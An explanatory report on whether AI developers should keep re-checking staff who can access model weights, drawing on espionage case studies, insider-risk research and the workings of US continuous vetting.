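# Continuous evaluation versus one-time hiring checks for AI company staff with privileged access

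## Privileged access at AI companies and the ways of checking people who hold it

Continuous evaluation is any ongoing process an employer uses to reassess a person's trustworthiness after hiring. Governments apply it to people who handle secrets. The US government, for instance, now runs automated record checks on these people between or instead of full investigations, which it calls continuous vetting. Companies that develop advanced AI face a similar choice about a much smaller group, the employees and contractors who can read, move or alter a model's files or who administer the systems protecting them. These privileged staff usually go through a background check before they start work. Whether companies should check them again later depends on how much harm they could do and what another check could find.

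### What model weights are and what a thief gains

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. They are stored in files that run to terabytes for leading models, but a person with the right permissions can copy them like any other file.

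The research organisation RAND (2024) explained why weights deserve closer guarding than a developer's code or data. Rebuilding a model from scratch takes the computing power, training data and know-how that went into it, whereas someone who has the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which an expert might infer from the weights themselves. The prices RAND cited are out of date, but they show how large the difference is. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while processing a thousand tokens, the word fragments in which such models handle text, cost less than half a cent, a rate at which $78 million would pay for more than eleven trillion words.

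A company that offers its model only through its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts. It loses that control over a stolen copy, which a thief can run on private machines and retrain to drop its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that the thief would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a legitimate developer.

The value of a stolen model has limits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that developers publish on purpose, notes that running and adapting the largest ones takes expertise, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. The same is presumably true of stolen models. A stolen model also loses value over time. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best ones anybody could download, so a thief may gain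 a lead of some months. That could still be worth a lot to a rival state, particularly if the model has a dangerous ability that no public model has yet.

Copying model weights is hard to reverse. A company can cancel a stolen password, but a copy of the weights on someone else's disk keeps working whatever the developer does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a developer who finds a hazard in a closed model can patch the model or withdraw it. Neither remedy affects a copy outside the developer's control. If the files reach the public internet, hosting sites can take them down. This stops casual users, but determined ones keep what they have downloaded or find the files elsewhere. A thief who publishes nothing may be worse, since the developer might never learn of the loss.

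According to the *International AI Safety Report*, there was no known case of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, writing earlier, counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its day, and arguably two, citing episodes at Meta and Mistral. The public record is a poor guide to the true number, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

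### Who can reach the weights

Using a model is different from holding its weights. When unauthorised people got into Mythos, a restricted model built by the developer Anthropic, the breach that Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* described was one of access to the model, and the developer could in principle shut the door again. Most employees of an AI company are in the position of ordinary users: they type requests and read answers. Direct access belongs to people whose work requires it. In a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, list the activities that need it as training, inference (running the finished model to answer requests), fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings. The people involved, and their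 routes in, are roughly these:

- Training engineers run the jobs that produce the weights. A long training run saves its progress at intervals, and each saved version is a usable model that the engineer may need to open, compare or move. Researchers who fine-tune a model or study its internals load copies in the same way.
- Inference engineers put the finished weights onto the machines that serve customers. They convert the files into faster formats and investigate faults on servers where the weights sit in memory.
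- Infrastructure administrators look after storage, networks and cloud accounts. They may never run a model, but an administrator who controls permissions can often grant them to himself, or copy a whole disk without caring what is on it.
- Security staff manage encryption keys, logins and logs. Some can read almost anything during an emergency, and some can switch off the alarms that would expose a colleague, or themselves.
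- Contractors arrive by several routes. RAND mentions outside specialists who configure servers and firms that handle a client's data-loss warnings. If a customer runs the model on its own premises, that customer's administrators join the list.

Job titles are a poor guide to who has privileged access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic had opened its internal systems to researchers from METR, an outside evaluation group. These researchers are not employees, and employee-level access may not include model weights, so determining whether they count as privileged staff would require a list of their actual permissions.

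The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number aggressively, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Security specialists use the term insider risk for the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) notes that the standard US government definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes careless administrators as well as spies. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) recounts press reports of an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of models by tampering with code. Details are thin, but the case suggests that a junior person with write access can do damage without stealing anything.

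Developers restrict what any one person can do with the files by limiting copying and requiring a second person to take part. But according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Until they can, they also have to know whether the people with access are still trustworthy.

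### Five ways of checking a person

The US government calls this work personnel vetting, which its page on the *Trusted Workforce 2.0* reform defines as the process of evaluating the trustworthiness of its workforce for designated positions. The definition includes private contractors as well as federal employees. Employers of all kinds use five methods, which differ in what they cover, when they operate and whose judgement they rely on.

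| Way of checking | What it covers | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time hiring check | Identity, education, past jobs, criminal record and sometimes credit, up to the day of the check | Once, before the person starts | The hiring side of the company, on whether to employ |
| Periodic reinvestigation | The same ground again, often with interviews, for the years since the last investigation | At fixed intervals, such as every five years | An adjudicator, on whether the person keeps the position or the access |
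| Continuous evaluation through records | New entries in whichever outside records the employer searches, such as arrests, lawsuits or unpaid debts | Soon after an entry appears, with a delay that varies by source | An analyst, on whether the entry is genuine and relevant; then an adjudicator |
| Self-reporting | Listed events in the person's own life, such as foreign contacts, arrests or serious debt | Whenever the person comes forward | The employee, on whether to speak; then the security office |
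| Activity monitoring | Conduct on the employer's systems and premises, such as logins, file transfers and door entries | All the time, or afterwards from stored logs | Security analysts, on whether to block or investigate; then managers |

An alert is a notice that new information about an enrolled person may need review. It proves very little, since the court record behind it may belong to someone else with the same name. Adjudication is the decision, made under written criteria, about whether the person may keep a position or access. Software can generate thousands of alerts, but somebody still has to adjudicate. An employer that buys a record-checking service without deciding who will do this has an incomplete process.

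Hiring checks vary widely in depth. Thiergart and colleagues propose scaling them to the sensitivity of the post, from a baseline check up to interviews with the candidate and their references. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes state-backed applicants who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote technical jobs, and concludes that conventional checks may not keep such people out.

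Activity monitoring differs fundamentally from the other four because it covers only behaviour at work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models the controls at an AI laboratory, including central security monitoring with anomaly detection, which is software that flags departures from a usual pattern. The modelled defences are designed to resist only unsophisticated insiders.

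A recent criminal case gives an idea of how such monitoring works in practice. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company first found the device, and camera footage then placed him near the room on about six occasions, though he had no authority to enter it. A camera the company added afterwards allegedly recorded him checking behind the television where the device had been. OpenAI reported no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights. A court has yet to test these allegations. If they hold up, the cameras helped identify a suspect only after the device had been found.

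### An engineer with gambling debts

Suppose an engineer with a clean record joins an AI developer, and her work requires her to load model weights. Two years later, in January, she starts betting on sports. Her savings run out in spring, she reaches the limit on two credit cards by June, and she misses a payment in July. The following winter, a lender sues her.

A security office would care about the debt because it gives an outsider something to offer, even though nothing in this story is a crime and most people in debt never steal anything. RAND lists bribery and extortion among the routes to model weights, and stresses that a recruiter can lie about who he is and what he wants. The approach might look like an offer of well-paid spare-time work testing a new product.

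Her hiring check is no help. It was accurate on the day, and there was nothing to find.

The engineer herself could give the earliest warning. If the company's rules list serious debt as something to report, she could go to the security office in spring, before any lender has complained, and explain the cause. But she would have to recognise that her situation was serious while still hoping to win the money back, and believe that speaking up was safe. She might report the debt after a few weeks, or never.

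What continuous evaluation through records can detect depends on which records the employer searches. Criminal records alone would never produce an alert. If credit data is included, the rising card balances could appear within a month or two, but an employer might sensibly ignore them because many reliable people carry high balances. The missed payment is a clearer sign. US lenders generally report a payment as late once it is thirty days overdue, so an alert in August is realistic, about seven months after the first bet. The lawsuit would appear in court records that winter. None of these entries would mention gambling, and the analyst would see a late payment that could equally have come from a divorce or a hospital bill. If she had borrowed from her brother or an illegal bookmaker, there might be no entry to find.

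A five-year reinvestigation is due in January of her sixth year, three years after the betting began. The investigator would probably see the late payments and the lawsuit, and might learn the reason in an interview, but by then she could have recovered, or already sold something.

Activity monitoring would miss the debt unless she placed bets on a work laptop. If she acted on an offer and tried to send weight files to an unfamiliar destination, monitoring might raise an alarm within minutes, with the transfer log as evidence. But because she moves such files every day for her job, the attempt would stand out less. By that point the company would be trying to stop a theft and would have no time to deal with its cause.

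### Losing access, losing the job and being offered help

If the August alert arrives and she confirms the debts, the company has to make separate decisions about her access, her employment and what support to offer. Different people should probably make them.

Access is the quickest thing to change and the easiest to restore. The security office can suspend her permission to load model weights the same afternoon, keep her salary the same and give her work that does not need them. It can do this as a precaution, without finding that she has done anything wrong, and lift the suspension once her finances are stable. She may still experience it as a punishment, especially if colleagues notice.

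Her managers and the personnel department decide whether to dismiss her, within the limits of employment law. Dismissal is much harder to undo, and its security benefit is limited because she would leave with her knowledge of the company's defences, a fresh grievance and no income to pay her creditors. In the OpenAI case, the company fired the engineer over an alleged deliberate act against it, whereas a missed card payment is not such an act.

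Help might mean debt counselling, treatment for gambling or an advance on salary. The company can offer it whether or not she keeps her access, and it is the only one of these responses that addresses the debt itself, which a recruiter would exploit. Someone outside the security office can provide it, and she may talk more freely to a counsellor who has no say over her access. The company would then have to decide what the counsellor must pass on and tell her before she starts talking.

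## Why a check at hiring misses risks that arise later

The engineer with gambling debts is an invented case, and it suits the argument for rechecking staff a little too well. She arrives honest, and her later debts leave a trail. For rechecks to be worthwhile with real people, four things have to be true:

1. People who do harm often become willing or vulnerable only after they join.
2. The change leaves signs that somebody could notice.
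3. The employer can see those signs in time.
4. Acting on them prevents the harm.

The argument for continuous evaluation requires that people turn to spying after they are hired, that they show signs beforehand, that the employer sees those signs in time, and that it responds well. If most spies already intend to spy when they are hired, an employer should spend its money on recruitment checks. If people turn later but show no signs, a recheck will find nothing. The last two conditions depend on the employer's vetting system, but the first two concern the people themselves, and past espionage cases offer some evidence about them.

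### Who already had access when they began

The best public collection of cases comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon set up in 1986 after learning that the Navy radioman John Walker had been selling secrets for some 20 years. PERSEREC's first study, in 1992, covered 117 Americans who spied. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covered 209. Most of the 209 were convicted of espionage or a related crime. The rest include people who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser offense. The researchers worked mainly from press reports, court papers and books.

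Herbig found that 138 of the 209 people across her three time periods, about two thirds, held a security clearance when the spying began. Another 62 had none, and the status of nine is unknown. Of the 62, ten passed on what they remembered from earlier cleared work, and two had kept documents to sell after losing their access.

Roughly two thirds of these spies had passed a check, since the government investigates people before clearing them, but they did not necessarily turn afterwards. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student, and she later worked for a series of US government agencies. She recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. Kendall Myers sought a Washington job with access to secrets because a Cuban officer told him to. None of the three is on Herbig's list of people who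 began without a clearance, so the two-thirds figure seems to include some who were foreign agents before they had access to secrets.

Other cases fit the argument much better. James Nicholson had been a CIA officer since the 1980s and had risen to station chief when he began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He blamed a bitter and costly divorce. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer working as a defence contractor, was 59 when he met a Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. They became lovers, and he started putting classified information into his answers to her research questions. An investigator would probably have found no warning of this when either man first entered government service. Their ages were not unusual either. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, 34 were at least 40 at the time and only 11 were under 30.

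Of the 207 people Herbig could classify as volunteers or recruits, 120 (58%) volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the others, friends recruited 22, and relatives recruited eight. A volunteer may have no foreign contact until he calls an embassy, which leaves a hiring investigator little to discover. Recruitment was even less common among the roughly 1,100 insiders covered in Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017). Outsiders had recruited or induced only 14% of them.

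The evidence therefore supports the claim that many people turn after they join, but does not give a reliable percentage. It is weakest for people who act out of loyalty to another country or cause, because that loyalty can grow during a career but may also be older than the job. Among those who began after 1989, such loyalty was the only or main motive for 24 people, almost as many as the 25 who acted mainly for money.

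### Debts, divorces and grievances

Herbig's appendix lists troubles in the lives of the 209 people, drawn from public sources. Unless otherwise noted, these occurred within roughly six months before the spying began. One person can appear in several rows of the table.

| Recorded circumstance | People | Share of 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
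| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Start of an extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Immediate financial crisis, as the apparent trigger | 16 | 8% |
| Conflict at work or with another person, as the apparent trigger | 16 | 8% |
| Unexplained affluence while spying | 44 | 21% |

In many of the cases, a problem builds up over some months, during which the person may think about spying and resist the idea. Then an event, which may be small, prompts them to act. Herbig's example is someone in the middle of a divorce who opens one more lawyer's bill.

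These figures are probably too low, because the sources leave out much about obscure spies. But they could also be too high, because reporters and prosecutors look for debts once they have a suspect. Some of the troubles, such as affairs, would never appear in an outside record, although a divorce would appear in court records.

How often grievance plays a part is less clear. Disgruntlement was among the motives in 59 (28%) of Herbig's 209 espionage cases, but Carnegie Mellon University found signs of it in only 4.6% of the insiders it studied. Grievance may matter less outside espionage, or employers may seldom record it. Coercion is rarer than its place in security training might suggest. It was the main motive in just five of Herbig's cases, all of which began before 1980, although successful blackmail may be especially likely to go undetected.

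The last row of the table also deserves caution, because unexplained wealth appears after the spying has started. This sign was still useful against Cold War spies, since catching one in his second year could protect many more years of secrets. But a spy at an AI developer can do enough damage by copying the weights once, so the developer needs signs that appear before the first theft.

### The critical path

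The best-known account of how those signs accumulate is the "critical path" of Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, which appeared in a CIA journal in June 2015. They borrowed the term from business and medicine, where it describes how the steps of a process depend on one another. Their version runs roughly in this order:

- **Predispositions.** The person brings something to the job, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, poor social skills or ties to an adversary.
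- **Stressors.** Events at work, at home or in the person's finances put pressure on those weaknesses. A stressor can be a welcome event, such as a promotion, if it demands a lot of adjustment.
- **Concerning behaviour.** Colleagues or managers begin to see arguments, absences, security violations or unreported foreign travel.
- **A poor response by the organisation.** Managers ignore the behaviour, fail to investigate it properly or react so harshly that they make things worse.

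The case of Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee convicted of espionage, shows that stressors can arise after hiring. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later doctors found that his wife had cancer. He did most of his spying in the three years before his wife died.

Shaw and Sellers illustrate the fourth step with a chief information officer whose company fired him for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and said he did it because security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way. The employer's conduct is therefore part of the path, and a good response can take someone off it.

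In one 2010 study, 92% of insiders had been through at least one bad experience at work before handing secrets to a foreign government. Another finding is that 80% of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention for concerning behaviour. In 31% of financial-sector attacks, other people, most often co-workers, had specific knowledge of the insider's plans or activities.

But these studies all cover known offenders and have no comparison group of employees who did nothing wrong. The "bad experience at work" category includes a poor performance review, a stressful environment and trouble getting on with others, which many loyal employees would also have experienced. If 85% of honest employees had (a hypothetical figure), learning that someone had a bad experience would raise the odds that he was a spy by a factor of only 92/85, or about 1.08. Similarly, an employer can learn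 little from the fact that a third of Herbig's spies had trouble with debt without knowing how many of their colleagues did.

The case files also leave out offenders who were never caught. They may have been calmer, more solvent and better liked than those who were, in which case the critical path describes the insiders who are easiest to notice. Cases of caught offenders therefore cannot establish Shaw and Sellers's claim that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". Shaw and Sellers do acknowledge that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever act.

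The critical path is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about than for predicting who will steal. It also supports checking people at hiring, because predispositions exist before employment. In an early study of insiders who attacked computer systems in critical infrastructure, 30% had significant earlier violations, including arrests. A hiring check could have found some of those violations. For the other 70%, an employer would have had to notice warning signs later, if there were any.

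### Aldrich Ames and Linwei Ding

Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962. According to Herbig, he began spying for the Soviet Union about 23 years later, in April 1985, and continued until his arrest in February 1994. Shaw and Sellers report that he had a severe alcohol problem and a long record of drink-related violations from before and after he joined. His money trouble came much later, when he had debts and his first marriage ended.

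A stricter investigator in 1962 might have rejected Ames for his drinking. The same rule would have excluded many drinkers who never spied, and rejecting him would have been a lucky guess, because his debts did not yet exist. Once Moscow was paying him, the signs became hard to miss. In 1989 he bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a government salary. The agency did look at him again during those years, and he passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. His case is strong evidence that risk can arise long after hiring and leave traces, but it also shows that people may fail to act on them.

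Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The next month, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own AI company in China without telling Google. When the Justice Department announced charges in March 2024, it said he had taken more than 500 files of AI trade secrets. The files concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centres and did not include model weights.

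Google discovered him through his activity on its systems when, in December 2023, it detected further uploads he had made while in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

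About three years passed between Ding's hiring and the first known copying, and Google took another 19 months to notice. The Justice Department described him as secretly working to enrich himself and two companies in China. That work also left signs outside the network, but they were a job offer, a company registration and an investor pitch, none of which would be reported by a service that watches for arrests and unpaid debts. Watching for outside ties might not have prevented the theft either, because the first uploads came before the job offer. The case supports the claim that risk can surface after hiring, but it gives much less support to the claim that useful signs appear before a theft.

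### A case that fits neither side yet

Ames and Ding are easier to interpret because the courts have settled what they did. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room, has only been charged. Prosecutors say he started at the company in July 2025 (Kanchwala, 2026, *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*), which would be about 14 months before staff found the device. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. According to ABC News, the FBI relies on the camera footage, searches he allegedly made about meeting rooms and calendars, and a second recorder in a bag that also held his wallet.

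His motive is unclear, and the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. Prosecutors have not accused him of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025, before he started the job, a Saudi venture-capital firm announced him as one of about 20 venture partners, according to 凤凰网's *揭秘被FBI逮捕的OpenAI员工* (2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by Fortune and of the Justice Department's notice. OpenAI would not tell Fortune whether it had allowed him to hold an outside investment role while he worked there.

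A hiring check could easily have turned up that public announcement, but a part-time role with an investment firm is no evidence of bad intent. He may have joined with a plan, formed one later, or have an innocent explanation that a court will accept. This would be an example of risk arising after hiring only if he formed a plan later, and the public record does not show whether he did. In October the Justice Department asked the court to keep him in custody (Combs, 2026, *Prosecutors call Saudi suspect and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'*). By 25 November he was out on bond and his lawyer was preparing to defend the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

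### An illustration with 500 staff

Even a small yearly chance that an employee becomes a threat after being hired can add up over time to more risk than a good hiring check misses. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose an AI developer hires 500 people and 0.5% of them, or 2.5 people on average, are a risk when they arrive. The hiring check catches 80% of those, leaving 0.5. Each year another 0.2% of the staff, or one person, becomes a risk. If nobody leaves and nobody catches the new cases, after five years there are about 5.5 risky people, 5 of whom became a risk after they were hired.

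The share of risk cases that arose after hiring is *rt* / (*rt* + *p*(1 − *c*)), where *p* is the proportion of staff who are risky at entry, *c* is the proportion of those people the check catches, *r* is the yearly rate of new cases and *t* is the number of years. This share doesn't depend on the size of the company.

| Assumptions | Missed at entry | Arose later | Share that arose later |
|---|---|---|---|
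| Starting case | 0.5 | 5 | 91% |
| Staff have been there two years, not five | 0.5 | 2 | 80% |
| Check catches only 20% | 2 | 5 | 71% |
| New cases are ten times rarer (0.02% a year) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2% risky at entry, check catches half | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 2% risky at entry, check catches half, new cases ten times rarer | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |

In the starting case, the later group overtakes the earlier one after six months. The last row of the table reverses the conclusion, and no public evidence rules that row out. Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies, and espionage data cannot supply them. Herbig's 138 cleared spies average about two a year in a country with millions of clearance holders, so known spies are far rarer than any of the "risks" in the table. The table counts people who might do harm, most of whom presumably never would.

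How long staff have worked at the company also matters. AI developers have grown quickly, and at a company where most staff joined last year, people who were already a risk when the hiring check missed them will make up a larger part of the problem than at an old agency where most staff have had long careers.

### Applicants who intend harm from the start

A security chief might look at the table and still spend the money on hiring checks, because hostile states can send people to apply. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". A trained agent backed by a government may also do far more damage than an indebted engineer acting alone. If each planted agent did ten times as much harm, the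 0.5 people missed at entry in the starting case would do as much harm in total as the 5 who turned later.

The Cuban cases strengthen this objection. Velazquez and Montes had trained in Cuba, where they practised for polygraph tests, before they built their government careers. Agents like these have little reason to run up the debts or get into the quarrels that a later check might detect. The best chance of stopping them may well be at hiring, when the employer can verify identities, question references and refuse access rather than having to revoke it.

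This is a good reason to improve hiring checks, especially for remote jobs, but they cannot replace later ones. A perfect identity check at hiring would have confirmed who James Nicholson was, but his divorce came more than a decade later. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. A company should divide its budget according to whether it thinks risks present at hiring or those that arise later are more likely and more damaging. A young company hiring hundreds of strangers a year could reasonably spend more on hiring checks.

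## How the US government's continuous vetting works

For decades, the US government rechecked most people with security clearances only once every five or ten years, so it could learn of a warning sign years late. Since 2018, it has been replacing that schedule with continuous automated checks.

### Reinvestigation every five or ten years

Under the old system, applicants for a clearance filled in a long questionnaire about their lives, and investigators compared their answers with official records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interviewed the applicants and people who knew them. Those who passed faced another investigation after five years for Top Secret or ten for Secret. In between, the government relied mainly on clearance holders and their colleagues to report any trouble.

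By spring 2018 the government had a backlog of about 725,000 investigations. New staff waited months to start sensitive work, and agencies put off reinvestigating people who already had access. According to the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025), an official account of the reform, clearing this backlog was the first task.

A fixed schedule finds trouble late even when there is no backlog. Suppose the government reinvestigates someone every *T* years, and an event such as a bankruptcy is equally likely to happen at any moment in between. If it happens *u* years after the last check, it waits *T* − *u* years for the next one. The average over all values of *u* from 0 to *T* is

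(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (*T* − *u*) d*u* = *T*/2

That is 2.5 years on a five-year schedule and five years on a ten-year one. On the five-year schedule, one in five events happens more than four years before the next investigation is due. If a late or slow investigation adds *d* years, the average becomes *T*/2 + *d*, so a one-year delay raises the five-year schedule's average from 2.5 years to 3.5.

The calculation assumes that investigators find the event when they look, and that its timing does not depend on the schedule. Someone who knows the schedule might wait for an investigation to end before doing anything wrong. The delay would then be close to the full *T*.

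Daily checks make *T*/2 negligible, but they do not remove *d*, which is now the time an event takes to enter a record plus the time someone takes to deal with the alert. The engineer with gambling debts left no clear sign in any record for about seven months, so checking more often would not have found her sooner. Automated checks also do not include the interviews that are part of a full reinvestigation.

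### From continuous evaluation to continuous vetting

Continuous evaluation is the earlier of two similar terms the government uses for its newer checks. It means automated record checks on people with clearances or sensitive posts. The Director of National Intelligence, who sets security rules for these people through numbered directives, established the policy on 12 January 2018 in Security Executive Agent Directive 6 (SEAD 6). In *Continuous Evaluation*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) describes the purpose as getting information sooner between reinvestigations. According to the Department of Commerce's *Continuous Evaluation*, the new checks supplement established procedures rather than replace them.

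Continuous vetting replaces periodic reinvestigation and covers nearly everyone who works for the executive branch, including soldiers, contractors, and civil servants who never see classified information. It is a central part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, which the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, launched in May 2018. OPM's *Suitability and Fitness* (2024) gives its legal definition as reviewing a person's background "at any time" to determine whether they still meet the requirements that apply to them.

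Continuous vetting also uses a wider range of methods than continuous evaluation. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials in charge of the reform, describes a combination of automated record checks, information that agencies hold themselves, and investigative steps triggered by a set date or a particular event. Continuous evaluation in the government's narrow sense is roughly the automated part.

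The government first enrolled people in national security positions. It then enrolled staff in "non-sensitive public trust" positions, who could damage confidence in the government by abusing their jobs but could not harm national security. In the same 2024 rule, OPM dropped the fixed five-year reinvestigation for public trust positions and extended continuous vetting to low-risk jobs.

### Enrolment, fingerprints and records

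Suppose the engineer with gambling debts works for a defence contractor and has a Top Secret clearance. When she applied for it, she signed a release that covers later checks as well as the first investigation, so the government does not need her permission for each new check. She could have refused to sign, but then she would not have got the clearance.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) enrols cleared contractors in continuous vetting. It is the government's largest investigator of personnel and, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025), makes 85% of federal clearance decisions. In May 2026, DCSA announced that cleared contractors would complete a new questionnaire every five years instead of being reinvestigated, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job site for people with clearances.

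The automated searches cover several kinds of record, and each has gaps:

| Records | What a search can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Arrests, charges and warrants | Conduct that never came to the attention of the police |
| Credit | Late payments, debts with collectors, bankruptcy | Loans from relatives or illegal lenders |
| Suspicious financial activity | Banks' reports of unusual transfers or large cash deposits | Money kept outside the banking system |
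| Foreign travel | Border crossings | What the traveller did abroad |
| Terrorism | Matches with government watchlists | People whom no agency has listed |
| Public records | Lawsuits, court judgments and property | Disputes settled privately |
| Clearance databases | Another agency's decision to suspend or refuse access | Concerns that nobody recorded |

Private employers have no comparable access to several of these sources.

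DCSA also learns of arrests through Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps the engineer's fingerprints and compares them with new ones entering the FBI's database. If police arrest her and send in her prints, the FBI notifies DCSA. Matching fingerprints is much less likely than matching names to mistake one person for another, but Rap Back misses arrests when police don't take prints or don't send them in.

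DCSA (2026) announced in February that it would extend Rap Back from a pilot with selected companies to the wider contractor workforce. Enrolment starts on 1 April 2026 with people whose fingerprints DCSA has received since May 2018. It then moves to people whose prints have been on file with the FBI since June 2010. Staff with no prints on file come last, on a date not yet set, and their employers may have to pay for fingerprinting. Companies had to give every cleared employee an FBI notice before the first enrolments, but employees did not have to sign it.

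### What she must report herself

Record checks reveal little about her relationships. That gap is part of the reason for SEAD 3, the directive on self-reporting, which took effect on 12 June 2017 (ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017) is the full text). For someone with a Top Secret clearance, the main duties concern:

- **Foreign contacts.** She must report any contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. She must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or the exchange of personal information. A single chat with a tourist would not normally count.
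- **Foreign travel and interests.** She needs approval for private trips abroad, and has to report foreign bank accounts, property, business interests and passports.
- **Money.** Reportable events include bankruptcy, a debt more than 120 days overdue and an unusual gain of $10,000 or more.
- **Home life and the law.** She must report an arrest, a marriage, a new live-in partner, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, and any attempt to blackmail her or draw secrets out of her.

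She also has to report certain worrying behaviour by other clearance holders, such as unexplained wealth. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, people must report some activities beforehand, or as soon as possible afterwards if they could not report earlier.

The duty to self-report covers contacts like Benjamin Bishop's affair with a Chinese graduate student, which a search of credit or arrest records would not have found. But a person who has decided to betray secrets is also likely to hide such a relationship, so self-reporting works best for people who are still honest.

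The engineer missed her first card payment in July, so her duty to report the debt under the 120-day rule begins around November. Reporting it earlier would probably help her case.

### From an alert to a decision

Suppose she reports nothing. In November, a credit search shows that her debt is now seriously overdue, and Rap Back picks up her arrest for drunk driving. Both events produce alerts.

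An analyst must first confirm that the alerts concern the right person by comparing dates of birth, addresses and other identifying details. The analyst also checks whether the information is new. If the person has already reported a debt, or an earlier investigation dealt with it, an alert about it adds little. The Performance Accountability Council counts such alerts separately from those containing information new to the government.

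An analyst then triages the alert, judging how serious and urgent it is. The analyst may close a minor alert, ask her for an explanation through her company's security officer, or send the case to investigators. An overdue debt together with an arrest would probably justify an investigation. Investigators would collect the police report and financial records and interview her, which might reveal the gambling. These follow-up cases take time, and the number DCSA had open rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during one quarter of 2026.

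The file then goes to an adjudicator, who decides whether she can keep her clearance. DCSA's *DOD CAF Whole Person Factsheet* (2021) describes SEAD 4, in force since June 2017, as the single set of criteria for these decisions. SEAD 4 has 13 guidelines, covering allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

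Each guideline describes a security concern, facts that could disqualify a person and facts that could reduce the concern. The guidelines on finances, alcohol and criminal conduct apply directly to her. Under the financial guideline, borrowing to pay gambling debts and hiding gambling losses are both warning signs. She could reduce the concern by showing that she has begun counselling, agreed a repayment plan and kept to it. Debts from an illness or a divorce would usually be easier to excuse, if she had handled them responsibly.

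Other problems can be mitigated in a similar way. Compass Rose Legal Group, a law firm, says that someone with past drug use may be able to point to the time that has passed, sustained abstinence and an end to contact with people who use drugs. None of this guarantees a favourable decision.

The adjudicator has to weigh all reliable information about the engineer, past and present, good and bad, which DCSA calls the whole-person concept. This leaves room for judgement, so two adjudicators could disagree about the same engineer. Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator who still has doubts must resolve them in favour of national security, so it is not enough that the engineer is probably harmless.

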